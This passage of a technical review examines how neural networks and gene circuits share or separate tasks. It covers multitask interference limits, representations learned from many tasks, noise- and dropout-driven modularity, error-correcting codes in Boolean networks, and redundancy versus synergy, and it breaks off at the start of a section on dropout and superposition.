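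One check is to remove the suspected shared units and recompute Q for the rest of the network. In the example, this leaves two unconnected pairs, and Q returns to 0.5. If many units serve both tasks, removing a few won't restore Q. Searching for the units whose removal raises Q most would inflate the score, so a fair comparison would run the same search on shuffled networks.

Other methods let a unit belong to several groups. Clique percolation starts from small sets of units that all connect to one another, such as triangles, and merges two triangles only if they share a link. It finds both groups in the example and puts the shared unit in each. It's less useful for ordinary layered networks, which contain no triangles because units connect only to the layers before and after their own. Link clustering avoids this by grouping the connections instead of the units. A unit then belongs to every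 group that contains one of its connections. Groups found by either method still need an ablation test.

### Tasks that can't run together

A part shared by two tasks can be harmless when the network does them one at a time but cause errors when it does them at once. Petri, Musslick and colleagues, in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, work out how many tasks a network can do at once. They treat a task as a link from a set of possible inputs, such as colours, to a set of possible responses, such as spoken words. Two tasks clash if they share a set of inputs or a set of responses. They also clash if the network has learned a third task that links the inputs of one to the responses of the other.

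The classic example from psychology uses colour words printed in coloured ink:

| Task | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| a: name the ink colour | Ink colour | Speech |
| b: read the word aloud | Word | Speech |
| c: press the button for the word | Word | Hand |

Naming a word's ink colour aloud (task a) clashes with reading the word aloud (task b) because both need speech, and b clashes with pressing the button for the word (task c) because both use the word. Tasks a and c have nothing in common, but they clash once the network has learned b. If the network is shown the word "green" in red ink and asked to do a and c together, it should say "red" and press the button for green. But processing the word for the button press also activates what the network learned for reading aloud, which pushes speech towards "green". The network can therefore do only one of the three tasks at a time. If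 it had never learned b, it could do a and c together. Learning a new task can reduce what a network can do at once, even when the new task isn't being performed.

For a larger set of tasks, the limit on how many a network can perform at once can be found from a graph with a point for each task and a line between every two that clash. The limit is the size of the largest set of points with no lines among them. Petri and colleagues tested this on 400 small trained networks that had learned between 4 and 30 tasks. For each number of simultaneous tasks, they used the combination that the network handled best. Accuracy dropped once the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the predicted limit.

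These networks shared as much as possible by design, because their fixed weights made all tasks with the same input use the same hidden representation. Giving each task its own representation should remove the indirect clash between a and c, since processing the word for c would no longer activate b's representation of that word. Petri and colleagues also trained networks of this kind. Their activity suggested room for 4.7 tasks on average, compared with the 2.8 that the theory predicted for full sharing. Accuracy still fell soon after the number of tasks passed 2.8. One possible reason is that the estimate counted two tasks as sharing only if their average activity patterns had a correlation above 0.5, so it could miss weaker overlaps that still cause errors.

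### How fast the limit bites

A little sharing is enough to make most combinations of tasks fail. Suppose a network has learned a random fifth of all the possible links between inputs and outputs. Two tasks with no ends in common can run together only if the network has learned neither of the two links that would connect them. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A set of n tasks has n(n − 1) such links, so the probability that all n can run together is

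p = 0.8ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

| Tasks attempted | Chance that all can run together | Average number completed, if one clash ruins the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.06 |

Under the harsh rule in the last column, attempting more than two tasks never helps. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more inputs, outputs and tasks makes no difference as long as the network still learns a fifth of the possible links. Petri and colleagues derive a more general formula with the same property, and its predictions were only slightly too high for simulated sets of tasks. The largest set of compatible tasks grows with the network, but a random set of tasks is very unlikely to be that set. If the network gets credit for every task it can complete, attempting more tasks helps, but with diminishing returns.

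How many tasks can run at once also depends on how the clashes are distributed. With six tasks and five clashes, five tasks can run together if the sixth is involved in every clash, but at most three can if the clashes form a chain, with each task clashing only with its neighbours. Petri and colleagues find the same pattern in large random graphs, where uneven clashes allow more tasks to run together than evenly spread ones. A network could therefore share a great deal and still run many tasks at once, provided the sharing is concentrated in a few of the others.

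Tasks can overlap in more places when a network has more layers. For networks with several hidden layers, Petri and colleagues assumed that the pair of neighbouring layers with the most interference limits the whole network, and this predicted the measured accuracy well.

The network of Shi and colleagues computes a² and ab at the same time from the same a, without conflict. Petri and colleagues would count these as one task with a compound answer, because their definition requires each task to be free to take its own input value. Their limit therefore applies only when tasks need different things from a shared part at the same time, not when they take turns or always use the same input value.

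### General representations from many tasks

Sharing severely limits a network's ability to run tasks together, but *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes how it also speeds up learning and improves generalisation. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) examines this trade-off in deep networks.

Generalisation improves because many tasks can depend on the same few facts about the world. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, described each example by five underlying variables, much as one might describe a berry by its colour and shape. The network received only a scrambled version of these variables, in which about 4% of the input units responded to any one example. Each task was a yes-or-no question whose answer depended on a random weighted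 sum of the five variables.

To test whether the network had recovered the variables, Johnston and Fusi trained a simple classifier on its last hidden layer to answer a new question, using examples from only half of the possible range. They then tested it on the other half. The classifier did poorly when the network had been trained on only one or two tasks, because the network had discarded almost everything those tasks didn't need. With eight tasks, the classifier got more than 90% of the unseen half right. With nine, a similar test recovered the values of the variables, accounting for over 80% of their variance, although the network had never been trained to report them.

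Fifteen tasks that depend on the same five variables can share a hidden layer that represents those variables. This advantage disappears when the tasks have no common structure. In another experiment, Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each variable into two or three parts, which makes 32 or 243 boxes, and randomly assigned each box a yes or no. The answers to one such task were almost no help in predicting the answers to another, and networks trained only on these tasks didn't develop a general representation.

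A network trained on 15 related tasks kept a strongly general representation even with more than 45 random tasks added. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the network solves the related tasks through one common structure and adds a smaller component to handle each random task more or less independently. The random tasks more closely resemble independent tasks with shared inputs, so this is some evidence that a network can share structure between tasks where that helps without forcing all of them into the same representation.

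### Why many answers pin down the variables

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a version of this result for networks that receive noisy evidence. A network with ideal answers outputs the probability of yes, which depends on how far the evidence is from the boundary between the two answers.

Suppose the evidence gives estimates of x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1, each with random error of standard deviation 0.2. One task is to judge whether x₁ + x₂ is above zero, and another is to judge whether x₁ − x₂ is. The estimated sum is 0.4 and the estimated difference is 0.2, each with an error of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28. If all true values were equally likely beforehand, the ideal answers are probabilities of 92% and 76%. Anyone who knows the size of the error can use these percentages to recover the sum and difference, and then x₁ and x₂. The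 network computes its answers from its hidden state, so the hidden state must also contain both variables.

Without noise, the ideal answers would both be 100% and would show only which side of each boundary the point is on. With only one task, the answer would give the sum of the two variables but not their individual values. The theorem therefore requires some noise and at least as many tasks as variables, with boundaries that point in enough different directions. It also shows that the directions for different variables approach right angles when random tasks greatly outnumber the variables.

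Recurrent networks trained with two variables behaved much as the theorem predicts. Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear readout on three quarters of the possible range and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it accounted for 96% of the variance. The directions for the variables became perpendicular only when the network had many more tasks than variables. In small transformers, they became perpendicular once there were as many tasks as variables. With more noise during training, three tasks gave as general a representation as 12 tasks with less noise.

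Individual units in both kinds of network responded to both variables, so the variables were separated by direction rather than by unit. The tasks were not separated, because each task uses all the variables. Removing the direction for x₁ would harm nearly every task. A network can therefore have a very orderly hidden layer while its tasks remain entangled. If half the tasks depended only on x₁ and x₂ and the other half only on x₃ and x₄, the same argument suggests that the two halves would have separate subspaces, because no variable would serve both.

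### Motifs that several tasks reuse

Tasks can share a process as well as a representation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks similar to the 20 in the 2019 study. They wanted to know what the clusters of units in that study were doing.

When the inputs to a recurrent network stay constant, its activity often settles into a pattern that no longer changes, called a fixed point. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the stimulus pushes the activity to one place on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus ends. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

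One network learned two memory tasks. In both, it saw a direction and had to remember it, then respond towards it in one task and away from it in the other. During the stimulus, the step that distinguishes the tasks, the network's activity moved to a different fixed point in each. After that, the network used the same ring in both tasks to remember and respond.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing the input that specifies the task from one setting to the other in small steps and tracking the fixed points. They counted a motif as shared if its fixed points moved smoothly without appearing, vanishing or changing stability. The method is better at showing that a motif is shared than at ruling it out, because the fixed points might have moved smoothly along a different route between the two settings.

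Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still reused motifs, so a shortage of units isn't the cause of this sharing. The tasks had common steps, and gradient descent found the common solution even when there was room for separate ones.

The networks of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, mostly learned two separate adders for a + b and c + d. This may be because each sum had its own inputs and outputs, so sharing an adder would have required extra connections to route the numbers in and the answers out. All 15 of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks used the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs, so a memory learned for one task could be used in any other. If this is right, tasks with a step in common are more likely to share components when they also share inputs and outputs.

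Silencing a cluster of units harmed the tasks that used its motif. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses lowered performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Silencing a cluster for responding away from the stimulus barely changed the activity in tasks that required a response towards it. As in the 2019 study, most clusters served steps shared by several tasks, but a few tasks had their own clusters. One of these tasks required the network to respond only when two stimuli matched. Networks with tanh units showed the same groupings of tasks, but along directions instead of individual units.

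Reusing shared components helped the network learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except remembering a direction and responding away from it. They then froze all the weights and trained only the connections from one new input, which signaled that this task was active. The network learned the task quickly. Training beforehand on just two tasks worked about as well, provided one included the memory and the other included the response away from the stimulus. When the earlier tasks didn't include responding away from the stimulus, learning was slow and unreliable. Because the old weights stayed frozen, learning the new task couldn't damage performance on the earlier tasks.

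The method did less well on tasks with unusual steps, such as responding to matching stimuli. The network learned these tasks better when it could change all its weights. Reuse is therefore a poor model for learning a truly independent task, which shares no steps with the tasks already learned.

### Two functions in one gene circuit

At the far end of the spectrum, every part of a network serves both functions. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, measured how often this is possible in very small gene circuits. They describe designs ranging from two separate circuits, through circuits that share some genes, to a single set of genes that does both jobs, and their search focused on this last kind.

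Each circuit had two genes, and a copy ran in each of 33 cells in a row, which could signal to their neighbours. One function was to spread a state from the middle cell to the whole row. The other was to make high and low activity alternate from cell to cell. The researchers tested all 1,200 possible wirings, each with ten million random settings of its link strengths and other parameters.

| What the wiring can do | Number of wirings | Share of 1,200 |
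|---|---|---|
| Spread a state | 584 | 49% |
| Make neighbours alternate | 632 | 53% |
| Either function, with different settings | 258 | 22% |
| Both functions, with the same link strengths | 72 | 6% |

If the two abilities were unrelated, about 308 wirings would have both, so the actual figure of 258 shows only a mild conflict between them. The last row has a much stricter requirement, that the links stay exactly the same while an outside signal switches the function by raising the background activity of one gene. Only 1,130 settings met it, or about one in ten million of those tried. This is presumably partly because random settings rarely produce either pattern.

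The 72 wirings were of two types. One type, the hybrid circuit, contains a smaller circuit for each function, both using the same two genes. Grouping the links can separate these smaller circuits, but grouping the genes can't, as with the triangles that share a unit. Only seven pairs of the simplest single-function circuits could be combined without requiring the same link to have opposite effects. Each of these combinations either worked as it was or needed one more link.

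Emergent circuits contain a smaller circuit for only one of their functions. In one example, a simple circuit that makes neighbours alternate gains two more links, and the complete circuit can then also spread a state, which no part of it can do alone. A researcher looking for one module per function would find one for alternation but none for spreading. The mechanism of spreading also differs from that in the simplest circuits, where a signal from a neighbour removes the cell's resting state and its activity jumps to the only stable state left. In the emergent circuit, the stable state itself moves, and the cell's activity follows it.

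Emergent circuits can't be taken apart, but they were just as robust as hybrids. Because their two functions overlap completely and the outside signal selects one at a time, the same cells can't perform both at once. This is the most extreme form of the limit that Petri and colleagues describe. Jiménez and colleagues also suggest that such circuits are hard for evolution to change, since most mutations would affect both functions. They suggest this may be why mammals as different as bats and whales have kept the same basic number of digits, since the genes that shape limbs also help to build many other organs. Their simulations didn't include evolution, so the size of this effect is unknown.

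## Noise that drives tasks apart

When two tasks share part of a network, an error in that part can spoil both. Ordinary artificial networks rarely make such errors, because a unit always gives the same output for the same inputs. But if the units are unreliable, any connection between two tasks can carry errors from one to the other. Some kinds of noise therefore separate tasks even without a penalty on connections.

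### Evolving with unreliable units

McCourt and colleagues studied this in Boolean networks, which biologists first used to model genes that switch one another on and off. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, a table determines the unit's next state from the states of a few other units. A unit with two inputs needs a table with four rows. Simulated evolution could change both the tables and the connections.

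One task was AND, whose answer is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The program set two of a network's eight units to the inputs and the rest to 0, ran the network for several steps, and read the answer from an output unit. After every step except the last, each unit had about a 1% chance of flipping to the wrong state, so a flip happened somewhere in the network roughly once every 13 steps. The number of steps varied a little, so a network had to hold its answer until the program read it. Selection depended only on how often the answer was wrong.

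The networks evolved error-correcting codes, which store a message in several places so that it survives errors. The simplest such code keeps three copies of an answer, storing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one copy flips and 000 becomes 010, the result is still closer to 000 than to 111. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, which is 3 for 000 and 111. A code whose codewords are all at least d apart can correct any number of flips below d/2.

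If each of three copies has a 1% chance of flipping, a majority vote is wrong 0.03% of the time. Halving that chance makes the vote wrong about a quarter as often. McCourt and colleagues found that the error rate of their best networks also fell faster than the noise did.

In a typical AND network, all eight units had opposite states for the two answers, so the two patterns were as far apart as possible. After a unit flipped, the network returned to its codeword within one or two steps. In over 80% of the 150 populations, the answer was wrong less often than a single unit flipped, and the median error rate was nearly ten times lower than the flip rate.

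These codes also protect a network from mutations. Even with the noise turned off, most single mutations destroyed the ability to compute AND in networks without a code, compared with only a small percentage in networks with one. McCourt and colleagues argue that this protection lets evolution search further for improvements, so a little error correction makes more of it easier to find. Networks with lower error rates had fewer fatal mutations, which fits the argument but is only a correlation. A direct test would compare how fast networks with and without codes improve under the same selection.

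### Three ways to combine two ANDs

To find out whether noise also separates tasks, McCourt and colleagues evolved networks that had to compute two ANDs at once. They tried three combinations:

| Task | First answer | Second answer | Structure that evolved with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | a AND b | c AND d | Two modules with no connections between them |
| Shared | a AND b | b AND c | Two modules, with connections between them only to pass on b |
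| Sequential | a AND b | First answer AND c | One code spread over the whole network |

The two parallel ANDs are fully independent, with separate inputs and outputs. Under noise, the networks split as completely as possible, so no error in one module could reach the other. Without noise, but with everything else the same, the connections looked random. In the shared task, the two modules had equal numbers of units, and each stored its own answer in its own code.

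This is strong evidence that noise can separate tasks on its own, since the networks had no changing goals and no penalty on connections. But McCourt and colleagues show examples for these tasks instead of statistics from many runs, so it isn't clear how reliably the modules appear.

They suggest that tasks separate because errors travel along connections, so they spread further and faster in a densely connected network, and because each extra unit is another place where an error can start. Suppose each of two tasks needs four units, the network runs for ten steps, and each unit has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. With separate modules, the chance of at least one flip among the four units that affect a given answer is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If all eight units affect both answers, the chance is 55%.

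Noise doesn't always favour smaller networks, because a code needs extra units to hold its copies. In another experiment, networks that could already compute a function of six bits without noise then evolved with noise. In the example shown, the network became modular and lost many units that had apparently contributed nothing. A unit seems worth keeping only if it prevents more errors than it causes.

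### Why the chained ANDs shared one code

The sequential task has only three possible pairs of answers, because the second AND can't be 1 when the first is 0. The table shows two ways to store these pairs in six units. The first digit of each pair is the final answer, and the second is the intermediate one.

| Pair of answers | Two separate modules | One spread-out code |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 000 | 00 00 00 |
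| 01 | 000 111 | 00 11 11 |
| 11 | 111 111 | 11 11 00 |

In the spread-out code, two units hold the final answer, two hold the intermediate answer, and two are on when the answers differ. Any two codewords differ in 4 units, whereas some codewords in the separate modules differ in only 3. With twice as many units, these minimum distances double to 8 and 6, so the spread-out code can correct any three flips, while the separate modules are guaranteed to correct only two.

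McCourt and colleagues attribute the spread-out code to the task having only three possible answers, but that can't be the whole reason. With a fourth codeword, 11 00 11, the same code could store every pair of answers to two unrelated ANDs, and any two codewords would still differ in 4 bits. Yet the networks that evolved for unrelated ANDs kept the two ANDs in separate modules.

The connections may explain the difference. A unit that registers whether two answers differ needs information from both tasks, and the links that carry this information can also carry errors. The sequential task needs some of these links anyway because one answer depends on the other. For unrelated tasks, the better code may not justify the extra links, though codes that mix tasks may justify them when whole units fall silent.

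### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained by gradient descent. Each of four inputs was a random number between −2 and 2, and each output had to be a different curved function of its own input. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

During training, random noise disturbed each hidden unit's activity, h. The noise averaged zero and had a variance of

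σ²|h|ᵅ

Here σ is the strength of the noise (0.1 in the main experiment), and α determines how quickly the noise grows with activity. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise, which is its typical size.

| Activity of the unit | α = 0 (additive) | α = 1 (Poisson) | α = 2 (multiplicative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Real nerve cells sometimes resemble the Poisson case, since their firing becomes more variable as it speeds up. The eigenvalue test found a separate group of units for each function when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0. Noise therefore separates tasks only if it depends on how active a unit is.

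### What the noise adds to the loss

In a network with one hidden layer, output k is the weighted sum of the hidden activities, Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ, plus a bias. Adding noise ηⱼ to each hidden unit j changes the output by Σⱼ wₖⱼηⱼ.

This change averages zero, but its square doesn't. Squaring the sum gives one term for each unit, wₖⱼ²ηⱼ², and one for each pair of different units. The terms for pairs average zero because the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in another. The average of ηⱼ² is the variance, σ²|hⱼ|ᵅ. Adding up the remaining terms for all outputs gives the extra loss that the noise causes on average:

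ΔL = σ² Σₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ²|hⱼ|ᵅ

Each outgoing connection therefore adds its squared weight times the unit's activity to the power α, all multiplied by σ².

When α is 0, the activity term is always 1, so the extra loss is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This is an ordinary L2 penalty, and mixing doesn't change it. In the small copying network, for example, the squared output weights add up to 2 whether the hidden units hold x₁ and x₂ or (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

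When α is above 0, activity matters too. In the earlier example where biases kept activity from going below zero, the average squared activity was 2 for separate units and 3 for mixed ones. Their average activities were 1 and 1.41. With σ at 0.1, the noise adds the following to the loss:

| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| α = 1 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| α = 2 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

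Mixing raises the loss only when α is above 0, which is also when Qian and colleagues found modules. Their networks were deeper and computed more complicated functions, so the example shows the direction of the pressure but not its size.

### Why linear networks stay mixed

Linear units don't need the biases. Without them, separate and mixed units have the same total squared activity, so multiplicative noise no longer favours separation. When Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy its four inputs under multiplicative noise, the connections stayed mixed.

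Poisson noise can separate a linear network into modules, depending on the data. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the absolute activities add up to 2 in the separate units and 2.83 in the mixed ones, so mixing is worse. If both inputs are 1, the totals are 2 and 1.41, so mixing is better. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network on examples in which only one input was nonzero at a time, and its units divided into groups, one for each input.

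### The same pressure without noise

Training with noise is slow and can harm performance, so Qian and colleagues also used the formula on its own as a penalty. For every layer, they summed each squared weight times its source unit's activity raised to the power α. The penalty ignores how noise in one layer would pass through later ones, but it still produced modules when α was 1 or 2.

Penalising activity alone also separated the functions, but it left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because a unit with very small outgoing weights can be active while adding almost nothing to the penalty, so training can bring it back into use. Tanh and sigmoid units gave weaker modules than ReLU units. Tanh and sigmoid outputs level off for large inputs, which weakens the penalty, and tanh is also nearly linear for small inputs.

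An L1 penalty gave sparse connections that Qian and colleagues did not consider modular, even in a linear network that only copied its inputs. This is surprising because the copying solutions with the lowest L1 total keep the inputs separate. In the deeper networks, the disagreement may come partly from how modularity was measured, since L1 left so few connections that the eigenvalues became unstable.

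Dropout did produce modular connections. If training silences a unit 5% of the time, the disturbance is −h when the unit is silenced and zero otherwise, so its average square is 0.05h², which grows with activity as it does for multiplicative noise. The near-copies that dropout creates are less likely to distort the eigenvalue test than to distort Q, because the test shows four clear groups only if units in different groups share almost no inputs.

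The penalty also limited sharing when the tasks required some. In one version, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying two of the functions. It combined them in the first layer, where they formed a single module, and kept four modules in every later layer. In another version, the network had to combine the results of the two functions instead. It kept four modules until the last layer, where it mixed them. This makes sense if mixing lets errors cross between tasks, because the network then benefits from mixing them in as few layers as possible.

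### The cost in accuracy and data

Stronger noise separates the functions more clearly but makes the network less accurate, even when it is tested without noise. Qian and colleagues found a steady trade-off between separation and accuracy in small networks, which have little spare capacity. They chose a noise strength of 0.1 for the main experiment because it was close to the balance point.

The penalty avoids the randomness of noise, but the number of examples it needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of functions. For a network to learn that output 1 doesn't depend on input 2, its training examples must include small changes in input 2 throughout the range of all the other inputs. If five values covered the range of one input, covering every combination would take 25 examples for two inputs, 625 for four and 390,625 for eight.

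If a network were built with each input already matched to its output, it could learn all the functions from about as many examples as it needs for one. Noise and the penalty can reveal that the tasks are independent, but learning this still takes many extra examples.

With enough data, the penalty made networks more resistant to noise that was absent from training. Qian and colleagues trained networks without noise, using either their penalty or L2, and then tested them with multiplicative noise. Networks trained with their penalty had lower errors once the modules had formed. Qian and colleagues suggest that in a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs cancel out before they reach an output, and noise disrupts this cancellation.

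They also tested networks with modules built in by a designer. A network had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from two opposite quarters of a disk, then predict its values in the other two. With a separate module for each input, the network usually predicted the unseen quarters about as well as the training quarters. Networks without this separation did much worse on the unseen quarters. In 2 or 3 of 20 runs, however, the modular network found a different function that fitted the training data but was wrong elsewhere. Both inputs contributed to one answer, so the experiment shows an advantage of processing inputs separately, but not of separating tasks.

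### Damage to the connections

Flipped bits and noisy activity disturb a network's signals while it runs, but noise can also make its connections wrong. In 2011 Høverstad evolved small neural networks, and McCourt and colleagues describe the result as one of the few earlier cases in which noise alone made networks modular. According to Ellefsen and colleagues, the proposed advantage of modularity was robustness to noise in the step from genotype to phenotype, which turns inherited instructions into a finished network. An error in that step stays in the network, whereas signal noise changes from moment to moment. Modules could help because a faulty connection inside one module can't directly affect the others.

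Two studies of built-in modules tested how networks perform when connections are faulty. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to determine whether the last N bits of a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The modular networks had a separate module for each value of N, and each module received signals from the one before it. The non-modular networks used a single group of units for all the tasks.

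The researchers then added random changes to the trained weights, in proportion to the weights' overall size, and counted how many tasks each network could still do with over 90% accuracy. The modular networks tolerated larger changes than the others, except when their modules had only five units. But changes to the units' time constants, which set how slowly each unit responds, harmed the modular networks more.

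The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modules. The modular networks had many more units for the same number of trainable weights. They also learned differently, because each new module started as a copy of the previous one while the older modules stayed frozen. Either difference could have affected their robustness.

In the modular networks, damaging the links between modules lowered accuracy more than damaging the connections inside them, and the harm built up along the chain. If each link had a 1% chance of passing on a serious error, the signal would get through 30 links intact only 74% of the time. Tasks that are independent wouldn't need these links, so separate modules might protect such tasks better than they protected the chained tasks in this experiment.

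In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained some networks' links directly and used a small second network to generate the links of others. Both kinds of network withstood damage better when their modules were larger, which the researchers attribute to greater redundancy. In modules with fewer than 60 units, the generated links withstood damage better than the directly trained ones.

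How the damage was applied may explain part of the effect of size. The total change to each set of links was the same whatever the size of the module. A module of 80 units had 6,400 links from the previous module, compared with 400 for a module of 20, so each link changed by only about a quarter as much. The damage also wasn't scaled to the size of the original weights, which makes the comparison between generated and trained links less certain. All the networks were modular, so the experiment can't show whether modules made them more robust.

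## Protection against damage that entangles tasks

Separate modules stop an error in one task from reaching another, but they also prevent one task's units from backing up the other's. To illustrate this drawback, suppose a network must store two unrelated bits, A and B, in six units that each output 1 for yes and −1 for no. A separate design keeps three copies of each bit. A mixed design keeps two copies of A, two of B and two of a third signal, "A differs from B".

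Any two of the signals in the mixed design determine the third. If both copies of A fail, the network can still compute A from B and "A differs from B".

Suppose each unit has a 30% chance of falling silent, which means that it outputs 0. The separate design loses A only if all three copies fall silent, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. Its chance of keeping both bits is therefore

(1 − 0.027)² = 0.947

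The mixed design keeps both bits if at least two of its three signals still have a working unit. Each signal has one with a probability of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the chance is

0.91³ + 3 × 0.91² × 0.09 = 0.977

Now suppose each unit instead has a 5% chance of flipping to the wrong answer. Nothing marks a flipped unit as faulty, so the best the network can do is choose the values of A and B that disagree with the fewest units, and choose at random among any that tie.

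| Damage | Both bits survive, separate | Both bits survive, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit has a 30% chance of falling silent | 0.947 | 0.977 |
| Each unit has a 5% chance of flipping | 0.986 | 0.982 |

The mixed design survives the loss of any three units, whereas the separate design loses a bit if all three units encode that bit. Both designs can correct any single flipped unit. When two units flip, the separate design recovers both bits in the 9 of 15 possible cases where the flips hit units for different bits. In the mixed design, two flips always leave a tie between possible answers, and guessing is right in 7 of the 15 cases on average.

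As long as units flip less than half the time, changing the probabilities doesn't alter which design is safer, but adding units does. With twelve units instead of six, the mixed design also becomes safer against flips, failing about 0.06% of the time compared with 0.23%. The kind of damage determines which design is safer only when the code is very small.

In the mixed design, the two bits tend to fail together. When damaged units go silent, it loses both bits 0.8% of the time, about 11 times as often as the separate design. Silencing the two A units does no harm. Destroying A alone requires silencing the "A differs from B" units too, and destroying B alone requires silencing those same units along with the B units. The mixed design therefore fails the usual test for modules, because no two groups of units without members in common can produce a double dissociation.

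### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the network can read the six units without error or extra resources. In the separate design, a single unit can read a bit by adding up its three copies and checking whether the total is positive. But no weighted sum of B and "A differs from B" gives A, so recovering A from them takes extra units, which can also fail.

Like the spread-out code that McCourt and colleagues found for chained ANDs, the mixed design needs connections between the tasks, and these can carry errors.

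The example also involves no computation, since the bits only have to be preserved. Storing mixed signals takes fewer resources than computing with them. The clearest results concern superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature is any property that the activity represents, such as the presence of a dog in a picture.) *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) units and m log m weights. Representing the features without computing on them takes far fewer resources. A code that stores features efficiently may therefore lose its advantage when a network has to compute with them.

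### Dropout and backup copies

Dropout is the closest thing in ordinary training to units failing at random. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that dropout favours polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

They treat each layer as a channel that can carry C bits, of which dropout erases a fraction D. If the network stores everything once, it loses the same fraction again at every layer, and after N layers it has about

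C(1 − D)ᴺ

bits left. If it uses a redundant code and repairs the damage at each layer, it can carry about C(1 − D) bits all the way through. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the first network keeps 11% of the original capacity and the second keeps 80%.

Their proof for a single layer uses a code in which a working unit never outputs zero, so the next layer can detect a failed unit from its zero output. The six-unit example relies on the same assumption. To test whether training can produce such codes, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to pass on its input under dropout. The information did not decay exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction.

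But a network can be redundant without mixing signals. Three copies of A also survive dropout, and each copy represents only A. Mixing signals provides protection with fewer units, which is useful when units are scarce.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the eigenspectrum, which lists how much a layer's activity varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variation, so the values fall steeply. Marshall and Kirchner trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and found that more dropout generally produced steeper spectra.

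This supports their claim about redundancy but not the one about mixing. In the six-unit example, if A and B are each yes half the time, the spectra are:

- separate: 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0
- mixed: 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0

The design that doesn't mix the bits has the steeper spectrum. The network also had only one task in the experiment with photographs, so that experiment could not have shown whether dropout mixes tasks.

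### Redundancy and synergy

A finer measurement distinguishes information that several units each hold from information that they hold only together. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, divide the information that two units, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

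R is redundancy, the information that either unit provides by itself. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second unit, respectively. S is synergy, the information available only from both units together. Two copies of A have one bit of redundancy about A. A unit for B and a unit for "A differs from B" have one bit of synergy about A, because neither provides any information about A by itself.

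Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units to compute either COPY, which outputs the first of two input bits, or XOR, which outputs 1 only if the bits differ. More dropout produced more redundancy in the hidden layers for both functions. It also made the COPY networks discard information about the second bit, which doesn't affect the correct output.

The researchers then permanently silenced units, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Silencing the most synergistic units first did more harm, especially in the XOR networks, which stayed fragile even after training with dropout. The COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their units were gone.

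Synergy protects a task only when it provides another way to recover the information the task needs. In the six-unit example, it helps A survive because the mixed design can either read A directly or combine the other two signals. When a combination of units is the only source of a piece of information, losing any one of those units destroys that information.

Learning several tasks also raised synergy. In another experiment, recurrent networks had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through two sets of inputs, and each task relied on one set, sometimes while ignoring the other. When training alternated between two tasks, synergy was higher if the tasks used different sets of inputs than if they used the same set. When networks instead learned two tasks with different inputs one after the other, synergy was lower, but the networks forgot part of what they had learned.

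Tasks that rely on different stimuli are close to independent, so this is some evidence, but not proof, that a small network mixes such tasks when it has to keep both. The synergy score is an average over pairs of units and doesn't show which task each unit serves. The dropout results from Proca and colleagues come from networks with a single function, so they don't show whether dropout makes several tasks share units.

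### Why dropout can reduce packing

If dropout favoured every kind of mixing, it should also increase superposition. In the experiments done so far, it mostly does the opposite.

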